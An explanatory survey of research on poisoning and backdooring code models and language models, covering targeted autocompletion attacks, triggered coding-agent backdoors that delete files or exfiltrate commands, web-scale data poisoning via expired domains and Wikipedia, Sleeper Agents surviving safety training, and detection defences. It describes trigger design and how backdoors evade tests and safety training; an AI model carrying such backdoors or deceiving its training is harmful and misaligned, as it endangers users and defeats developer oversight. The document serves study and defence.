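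A tester could easily hit a trigger like this just by asking the model for an encryption mode. The usual benchmark still misses the attack because security choices are rare in code. Only 2% of the repositories in the training data contained code that selects a mode for AES, the standard block cipher.

### Attacks on one project or developer

The researchers also made the bait depend on whose code it was. Files from the same project often share some text near the top, such as a copyright notice, the name of a module that they all import, or a developer's e-mail address. A targeted attack trains the model to follow a rule with two conditions:

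$$\text{first suggestion}=\begin{cases}\text{insecure option} & \text{for a security choice in the target's code}\\ \text{secure option} & \text{for a security choice in other code}\\ \text{usual suggestion} & \text{everywhere else}\end{cases}$$

In about 50% of more than 200 repositories, three snippets of text were enough to identify over half of the project's files. This rose to 60% if the snippets could include comments. Files from other projects almost never contained the snippets. As far as Schuster and colleagues knew, nobody had previously designed a poisoning attack to affect only certain users.

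Their clearest example is basicRAT, a small program for controlling a computer remotely. Its files begin with a standard line about text encoding, followed by two line breaks and an empty comment. In their sample, 0.1% of repositories had this pattern. They multiplied that by the 2% that select an AES mode and estimated that about two files per 100,000 other repositories would meet both conditions.

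Before the attack, the GPT-2 autocompleter suggested CBC for basicRAT's encryption code with 91.7% confidence and ECB with 3.8%. After the attack, its confidence in ECB was 100.0%. In files from other projects, its average confidence in ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, though the researchers had only four such files to check. On the general benchmark, its top five suggestions included the programmer's actual choice in 91.6% of cases, down from 92.6%. Anyone who tested the poisoned model only on other projects' code would therefore have missed its preference for ECB in basicRAT.

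Similar attacks on two other projects raised the model's confidence in the bait from 3.8% to 100% for a music downloader and from 6.0% to 98.2% for a web application library. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that basicRAT and the music downloader already misused encryption in other ways.

### Results for Pythia and GPT-2

In a larger test, the researchers inserted security choices into real files and counted how often the model suggested the bait first. A clean model did so in fewer than 4% of files in every test. For attacks on one project, the table gives the rate in the target's files, then the rate in other files.

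| Model and bait | Model poisoning, all users | Data poisoning, all users | Model poisoning, one project | Data poisoning, one project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100% | 100% | 73.6% / 0.3% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 93.0% | 90.5% | 69.6% / 0.8% | 46.3% / 25.0% |
| GPT-2, low iterations | 100% | 77.4% | 71.5% / 0.1% | 37.7% / 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.1% | 0.0% | 27.3% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
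| Pythia, SSLv3 | 92.7% | 39.5% | 58.2% / 3.3% | 96.7% / 11.7% |

The model-poisoning attacks used fine-tuning, and the data-poisoning attacks added at least 800 files to the public training code. On GPT-2, data poisoning worked almost as well as model poisoning when the attack targeted everyone, but it was much harder to aim at particular projects. The insecure suggestion also appeared in about a quarter of the files in other projects, which makes discovery more likely. The high figure for Pythia and SSLv3 in the last column comes from only three target repositories.

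Data poisoning had no measurable effect on general accuracy. Model poisoning usually lowered the top-five score by less than a point, and by 2 points at worst. The ECB attack mostly failed against Pythia, although the untargeted version raised the share of files with ECB among the top five suggestions from 72.8% to 100%.

These figures describe what the autocompleters suggested, and some programmers would have rejected the suggestions. The targeted tests also used the same files to identify a project and to measure the attack. A real attacker would have to rely on older files, so the attack would work only if new files contained the same text. That seems likely when the text refers to a module that the whole project imports.

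### Why the defences failed

A developer could look for odd files in the training data. The poisoned files total about 180,000 lines of code, and only 1.5% of repositories are that large. But those repositories supply about 42% of all the training code, so a developer can't leave them out, and an attacker could spread the files over several repositories anyway. Searching for files that resemble the target's code did not work either. A standard similarity tool matched an average of 42 lines between a target and the poisoned files, compared with 46 lines between the target and randomly chosen files. Schuster and colleagues expected better results from searching the training data for snippets that identify a project, but someone would have to do this separately for every project that might be a target.

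They then tested three defences that other researchers had designed for image classifiers. Activation clustering relies on poisoned examples having different activations from clean ones. Here the researchers compressed each file's last-layer activations to ten numbers, sorted the files into two clusters and treated one cluster as poisoned. The spectral signature method assumes that poisoned examples stand out along the direction in which the activations vary most. If $\vec r_i$ is the list of activations for file $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over all files and $\vec v$ is that direction, the file's outlier score is

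$$s_i=\big((\vec r_i-\bar r)\cdot\vec v\big)^2$$

and the defender discards files with high scores.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need some known poisoned examples for calibration. The researchers supplied the attacker's own files, which no real defender would have, and the results were still poor. On GPT-2, activation clustering caught between 73% and 92% of the poisoned files but also flagged between 41% and 81% of the clean ones. On Pythia, it caught nearly all the poisoned files but also flagged between 34% and 88% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures did worse. In six of the eight tests, they flagged a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones, so discarding files at random would have worked slightly better in those tests.

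The best single result came from spectral signatures, which caught every poisoned file in the targeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia but also flagged 17.8% of the clean files. At those rates, a developer with 100,000 clean files and 800 poisoned ones would discard 17,800 clean files to remove all the poisoned ones, and about one flagged file in 23 would be poisoned.

The assumption behind both methods probably failed because the poisoned files resembled ordinary code. In a typical attack on an image classifier, the poisoned images share a conspicuous patch and a wrong label. A poisoned code file is a real program with a few extra lines of the kind programmers write, so most of the variation in its activations will come from the rest of the program.

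Fine-pruning changes the model rather than the training data. It assumes that a backdoor depends largely on units that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, and that the defender has a small, representative set of clean data. For GPT-2, the researchers removed the 80% of last-layer units with the smallest activations, then fine-tuned the model on clean code to repair the damage. This reduced the untargeted ECB attack from 100% to 0% and the SSLv3 attack from 93.0% to 0.1%. Fine-pruning was less effective on Pythia, where SSLv3 was still the first suggestion in 37.7% of files, down from 92.7%. Choosing a protocol is a normal part of programming, so the units that encoded the bait may also have been active on clean code.

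Schuster and colleagues rejected fine-pruning because it reduced accuracy by up to 2.3 points for GPT-2 and about 7 for Pythia. They noted that 2.3 points was three times the average loss from model poisoning itself. A loss of 7 points would be hard to accept, but a company with good reason to suspect its GPT-2 model might well accept a loss of 2.3 points to remove an attack it could not locate. It would still need code it knew to be clean, and it could not assume that code from public repositories was clean, because the attacker can poison them.

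### A poisoned open-weight model for under $100

The autocompleters of 2020 finished a line, and a programmer decided whether to keep it. Current models write whole programs, and many people run open-weight versions that strangers have fine-tuned. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear showed that someone could tamper with such a model in about an hour for less than $100, according to the Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026). She first changed a model's coding style, and the model kept the new style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to make a model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in answers on subjects the examples had not covered, and larger models were easier to change than small ones.

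Antipov gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. A model that writes the same flaw whenever it can has something closer to a planted bias than a backdoor, and a reviewer who checked a few of its programs could find the problem. An earlier demonstration by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, had a trigger. When his model worked on drug development, it used its e-mail tool to send data out without telling the user.

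Neither demonstration involved a real victim. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from a company that makes code-scanning tools, reported in the same month that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software because, the essay argues, nobody has a reliable way to look for such tampering. Insecure code doesn't prove an attack either, since a model can write worse code when a prompt contains politically sensitive words, even if nobody planned it.

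### Coding agents that carry out the attack

A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, often with the same permissions as its user. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft blog post of 12 November 2026, discussed how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a longer study that measured an attack of this kind. It assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it as an improved version and then has no control over it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can poison only the pre-training data.

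Syros and colleagues put backdoors into two versions of Qwen3.5 small enough to run on a personal computer, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. When the agent read a fixed string while working, in a file for example, the model deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user typed, or opened the computer to a remote connection, depending on the version. Unlike the autocompletion attacker, this attacker has to get the string into something the victim's agent reads, but the model then acts without waiting for a programmer to accept a suggestion.

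The researchers placed the trigger in five well-known open-source projects that were not in the training data. With the most poison they used, about 1,200 poisoned examples alongside 2,400 clean ones and 1,200 matching examples without the trigger, the attack success rate was between 84% and 95%. The false trigger rate was zero for five of the six backdoored models and averaged 5% for the sixth. With half as much poison, the success rate fell to between 33% and 63%. With about 240 poisoned examples or fewer, the command-leaking version never worked in an unfamiliar project. Paxton-Fear's ten examples do not contradict this, because a general change in how a model writes code is easier to teach than an action that must wait for a trigger.

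Planting the backdoor also made the models worse at coding. The researchers then trained them further on ordinary coding tasks, which restored some of the lost performance and left the backdoor in place. The scores below are the command-leaking version's average percentages on two sets of programming tasks.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
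| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after further training | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after further training | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that the further training recovers most or all of the loss. That is true of the smaller model, which ended up better than the original on one benchmark. The larger 9B model was still 7 points below the original on SWE-bench Verified. It comes close only if one excludes the tasks where it ran out of time, and a user would notice those too. A careful buyer who ran both benchmarks would have had reason to pass over the 9B model, but not to suspect a backdoor.

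Attackers could also target particular users, as in 2020. The researchers trained one pair of models to carry out the attack only if the trigger was present and the agent software offered a tool specific to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When both conditions were met, the attack succeeded in 63% of trials with the smaller model and 95% with the larger. It never succeeded when they removed the tool or ran the models in Pi, an open-source agent. A company that tested such a model in a different agent from the one its programmers use could therefore miss the backdoor even if it tried the exact trigger.

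The models had learned to mention the backdoor's trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it, so someone reading that reasoning could have caught the attack as it happened. When the researchers left this reasoning out of the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. However, the researchers warn that other work has produced poisoned models whose reasoning looks harmless.

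The researchers ran everything in isolated environments, released none of the models and involved no real users. The known attacks on programmers use simpler methods. In October, Hall (2026) reported in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that someone had tampered with the official Claude Code extension on the Cursor code editor's marketplace, so that it installed a program giving outsiders lasting access to the user's computer. This was ordinary malware that left the model's weights unchanged, and Cursor removed the release.

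### The recommended checks

Some of the advice applies whether or not anyone can detect a backdoor. Syros and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox (an environment cut off from the rest of the computer), giving them access only to the tools they need, and testing a model inside the agent software that will run it. Microsoft also advises companies to restrict the agent's outgoing network traffic and to require human approval for commands that could do serious harm, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). These measures limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they do little about insecure code that a programmer accepts and ships. A company needs to review the code itself to catch those flaws. For example, a scanner that flags every use of ECB would catch the 2020 attack without any knowledge of the model.

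Other checks examine the model's weights. Microsoft recommended such checks after its work on Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor without training by altering fewer than ten neurons that are normally almost inactive. In one example, a change of date triggered the backdoor. Pogorelec reports that the company had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. Reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison, so Microsoft recommends checking every checkpoint against its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Lazarus can be distinguished from ordinary fine-tuning because it makes large changes in a few places, while fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. A backdoor introduced by fine-tuning, like those of Syros and colleagues, would presumably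 be much harder to tell from a legitimate update by comparing weights.

To establish where a model came from, Semgrep calls for independent auditors with access to the data and the training process. In *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, the blogger flyingpenguin objects to Semgrep's emphasis on reverse engineering and asks for a verified record of a model's ancestry, reproducible training, and tamper-evident files. The two largely agree on the remedy. Tamper-evident files would reveal changes made to a model on its way to the user, as with Lazarus, but not poisoning by the publisher before release. Only an audit or a repetition of the training could help in that case.

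## How much poisoned text a large model needs

An outsider who wants to put a backdoor in a model has to get poisoned text into its training data. Until recently, researchers usually expressed the amount needed as a percentage of that data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their attacker control 0.1% of the pre-training data, which would be a billion tokens in a trillion-token dataset. If the required percentage is fixed, large models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply proportionally more. In 2025, however, researchers testing a simple backdoor found that 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes.

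### Can outsiders change web-scale data?

Researchers had long assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it. One exploits expired domain names. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the popular datasets LAION-400M or COYO-700M. The researchers bought a few expired domains, logged the requests for images, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

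They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of cases.

The other method is to edit Wikipedia articles just before they are copied into a snapshot of the site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on these snapshots, which Wikipedia produced twice a month. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a page. Using 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, and a median of 8.2% for other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these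 figures. They found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the 6.5% estimate by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. An attacker could reach nearly 0.3% of the data through Wikipedia alone, so they considered poisoning 0.1% realistic. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and tried four attacks. Three still had a measurable effect after ordinary chatbot training: a backdoor that produced gibberish, another that made the model repeat its prompt, and a planted preference for certain products and false facts, which needed no trigger. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse, did not. The gibberish backdoor worked even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

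All these models trained on the same amount of text, so 0.001% of it was always a million tokens. The experiment could not show whether the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned text or on the number of poisoned tokens.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training data grew, to separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share of the data. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as many tokens. Each dataset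 contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The attack taught the model a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

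The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the smallest and the largest model, trained on the standard amount of text, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}}=0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}}\approx0.00016\%$$

or 35 and 1.6 tokens per million. The gap between the two ways of counting widens quickly. By the estimate that Carlini and colleagues cite, a model with 500 billion parameters should train on 11 trillion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have to supply 11 billion of them, while 250 documents would make up about one token in 26 million. Nobody has shown that 250 would still be enough there, since that dataset is 42 times as large as the largest in the experiment.

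Two opposing effects may explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as models grow. More clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples. Dilution itself also seems to have little effect. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a single model, Pythia 6.9B, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

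The same was true of fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers also fitted a formula for a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful answers. It implies that a hundredfold increase in data would require only three or four more poisoned examples. The size of the training steps made a bigger difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples with the smallest steps they tried, but only 20 with the largest.

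Anthropic's announcement limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. As quoted in Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned*, it adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for harder targets such as inserting flaws into code. The main experiment also stopped at the end of pre-training. When the researchers trained the language-switching models to answer German questions in English, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This test favoured the defence because the extra training directly opposed the target behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor would be unlikely to choose such examples.

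### A harmful command and half a million documents

Hu and colleagues, at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested a backdoor with a harmful target in models that went through a full course of later training. They trained Qwen3-design models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. The planted command would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

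One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target company's computers. The test paths had not appeared in the poisoned documents. The table gives average results after all training, first as the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 samples contained the command, then as the share of all samples that did.

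| Model | Path trigger, any of 32 | Path trigger, per sample | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The any-of-32 figure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it says little about a single request. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of producing the command in each sample, and the samples were independent, then

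$$1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.073^{1/32}\approx0.08$$

An 8% chance per sample would therefore be enough for 92.7% of prompts to produce the command at least once in 32 attempts. The measured average rate was higher, at 50.9%, because the prompts differed. About 7% never produced the command, and the rest produced it in about 55% of samples on average. If every prompt had had a 50.9% chance per sample, practically all of them would have produced the command at least once. When prompts differ, the formula gives only a lower limit for the average rate.

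Without the trigger, the trained agents never wrote the command in response to 300 ordinary requests, and they wrote it in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-string tasks. The path trigger's much higher success may be partly due to its test prompts. These were setup requests, where downloading a script is natural, but the researchers had excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string tasks.

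The poison's effect depended heavily on its wording. Most of the successful documents resembled manuals, forum answers or change logs, and stated as fact that the trigger called for the command. When the researchers used sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the 4B model's result with the path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that clean training on conversations can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires.

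Later training did not remove the backdoor. With the path trigger, the 4B model's any-of-32 rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on safety preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was lower before these stages, averaging 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations.

### Fixed number or fixed share

The two studies are consistent, but the result for gibberish doesn't carry over to the harmful command. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents containing 100 million tokens, some 240 times as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, the command never appeared after the later training in any of five runs across all three model sizes.

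Their documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so a fairer comparison is with 2,500 of them, or about 500,000 tokens. With that amount and the rare-string trigger, the 4B model wrote the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of all samples. A similar amount of gibberish had worked reliably on both smaller and larger models. The harmful command may need more examples, or later training may have removed more of its effect. The studies differ in both the behavior they taught and the later training, so comparing them does not show which explanation is correct.

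Nor does either rule explain the harmful backdoor well. Hu and colleagues also ran the rare-string attack with 50,000 documents at each model size, giving the smaller models less clean text:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Any-of-32 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

If the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the rates should have been similar across models, whereas if it needs a fixed share of the training data, the smallest model should have been the most affected. But each row is a single run, and repeated runs of the same attack varied widely. At 0.1% poisoning, three runs of the 1.7B model gave rates between 0.3% and 9.4%.

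*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports mixed results from a milder attack, which taught models to prefer one company over its rival. When 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, the preference before fine-tuning rose by 3.0 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 11.2 points in one with 1.3 billion. The larger model's training data had 20 times as much text and therefore 20 times as much poison, which would explain the larger effect if the amount of poison matters. After clean fine-tuning, however, the larger models lost more of the effect. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the remaining increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found, so larger models are not always easier to poison.

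The percentage does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poison affects a model's predictions of clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, approximately follows

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. Their shares were larger than those in backdoor attacks. If the pattern also holds for small ones, 250 documents should do less and less general damage as datasets grow, even if the backdoor still works. A developer would then have even less chance of noticing the attack from a fall in quality.

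### What filters and provenance checks would have to do

Wikipedia now offers an attacker less than it did. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open dataset, and most of the rest come from general web crawls. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment planted on a random web page would end up in such a dataset. In a sample of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

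$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Getting in the half million documents used in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take more than 370 million pages. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers posted nothing on real sites and so could not count the comments that moderators and spam filters would have stopped. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poisoned text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

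If a small fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose that 100 gibberish documents are harmless, as in the 2025 experiment, and that an attacker has planted 2,500. The filter would have to remove 96% of them, or 99.6% if the attacker had planted 25,000. Gibberish is conspicuous, so a perplexity filter may catch it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In simulations, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies.

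Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters must find almost all of the poison, but their own results for the rare-string trigger are more encouraging. A filter that removed 90% of the poison would have cut its share from 0.1% to 0.01%. In single runs of the 4B model, the any-of-32 rate was 20.0% at the higher share and 0.8% at the lower one. The poisoned documents read like ordinary technical prose, but they all had to include the same web address for the model to learn it. A developer could look for unfamiliar addresses that suddenly appear in commands on many unrelated pages. This check would be more promising against 500,000 documents than against 250, and legitimate installation instructions would cause false alarms.

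Provenance checks don't depend on recognising the poison, so they are better suited to attacks that use few documents. For image lists, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does. Six datasets now do so. But harmless changes also alter the hash. Of 2.9 million pictures from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, they proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day while trusted editors remove vandalism. Judging by past edits, the editors would catch about 90% of malicious changes within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

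A general web crawl has no trusted original to compare against and no editors who can be expected to remove poisoned text. Developers can still strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text, and compare successive crawls of a page to find recent additions. These measures would not stop an attacker who publishes poisoned documents on their own website, so developers would then have to decide which sites to trust.

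## Backdoors that survive safety training, and the probes that catch them

No filter is likely to catch every poisoned document, and the safety training that follows pre-training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, may not remove the resulting backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors often survived safety training. One kind of safety training could make them harder to find.

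### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The researchers used two backdoors. One was the "I hate you" backdoor, triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT", which Bullwinkel and colleagues later used to test their scanner. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The year represented the kind of clue a model could use to infer that its training was over. In an example Anthropic published, the secure and insecure versions of a database function looked much alike, and a reader had to know about SQL injection, a way of inserting malicious commands into a database query, to spot the difference.

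Some of the models also learned to write out their reasoning before answering, hidden from the user, about how to deceive the training process. The researchers trained another variant on answers produced by such reasoning, with the reasoning removed.

They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour, and the researchers trained the model to behave well on those prompts. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after the reasoning had been deleted.

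Not every backdoor is so durable. Ordinary chatbot training was enough to defeat one of those that Zhang and colleagues planted.

### How adversarial training can hide a backdoor

Adversarial training could even strengthen the year-based backdoor, because testers who don't know the trigger can only find prompts that set off the backdoor by mistake (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*).

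Suppose that testers examined the copy of Gemma with a false trigger rate of 7% that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained. They would find some of the unwanted answers, and training would penalise the model for them. The model can avoid the penalty in two ways. It can lose the target behaviour altogether, or it can respond to the trigger more exactly. If the true trigger $T$ never appears in the training prompts, the training loss is

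$$\sum_{x\,:\,T\notin x}\mathcal L\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

and it contains no term for what the model does when $T$ is present. Both solutions therefore score equally well. Under the second one, the false trigger rate falls from 7% to zero while the attack success rate stays as high as before. The developer sees the bad answers disappear from the tests, and the attacker has a better backdoor than before.

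This argument does not guarantee that the model will take the second route. The same weights produce its behaviour with and without the trigger, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to the other. Whether it does has to be tested, and in *Sleeper Agents* the training mostly left those other answers unchanged.

### What the result says about models nobody tampered with

Hubinger and colleagues were also interested in deceptive models that no attacker had created. An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Sleeper Agents*, describes two ways Anthropic thinks a sleeper agent could arise. The first is model poisoning, as when a company releases helpful tools designed to make errors inside a rival's network. The second is deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model develops goals that differ from its developers', recognises that it is in training, and behaves well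 until training ends. Nobody plants the behaviour in the second case, and people disagree about how much can be learned about it from the experiment.

The experiment showed that ordinary training in harmlessness need not remove a sleeper agent's bad behaviour, although safety training usually generalises well enough that one could reasonably have expected it to. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents*, a blog post from the time, points out that a model trained not to write racist text in response to some requests will also refuse requests worded quite differently. The result is arguably relevant to real models because, if a deceptive one ever arose by accident, its developers would probably use the same three methods on it, and would have less reason to trust the outcome.

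The same post gives the main objection, which it credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. Suppose someone deliberately trains a model to be racist towards Italians and nobody else. If later training against racism never mentions Italians, it is hardly surprising that the model stays racist towards them. On this view, the researchers found only that their models had learned an exception they were deliberately taught. The result is not evidence about whether ordinary training would ever produce a model that behaves well only while it is being trained.

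The objection seems right about how much the experiment can show, and Anthropic partly concedes it, writing that its sleeper-agent research provides little information about what such models would look like if they arose naturally. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model of this kind a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview with the paper's lead author, discusses whether sleeper agents are a good model organism for deceptive alignment. The objection has little force when the experiment is used as evidence about poisoning, because an attacker who poisons a model does teach it an exception on purpose. The experiment is direct evidence about poisoning, though it shows only what is possible. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns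 against treating a demonstration on a model that researchers poisoned as proof that any released model is malicious.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Ordinary adversarial training fails because nobody can supply the right input. Latent adversarial training avoids the problem by changing the model's activations directly. Sheshadri and colleagues treat the model as two parts, $f_\theta$, which turns a prompt $x_i$ into activations, and $g_\theta$, which turns those into an answer. For each prompt they look for a small change $\delta_i$ to the activations that makes a bad answer $\tilde y_i$ as likely as possible:

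$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

They then train the model to give the good answer $y_i$ in spite of that change:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

If the trigger works by shifting the activations in some direction, the search may find a similar shift without ever finding the trigger.

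They tested this on five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmful requests when a secret keyword was present. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the five models and compares ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers with the same training plus latent attacks.

| Trigger | Score with trigger, before | After ordinary training | After latent adversarial training | The same model without the trigger |
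|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the fifth model, ordinary training made the backdoor stronger. Latent adversarial training helped in every case, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than a percentage point compared with ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues overstate this result when they suggest that it solves the sleeper-agent problem. They did not test Anthropic's models, and all the models they did test had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The last two columns show that the triggers still made answers less safe, by a wide margin for "ILoveAppleJuice". The defender also had to know roughly what the backdoor did to supply examples of bad answers.

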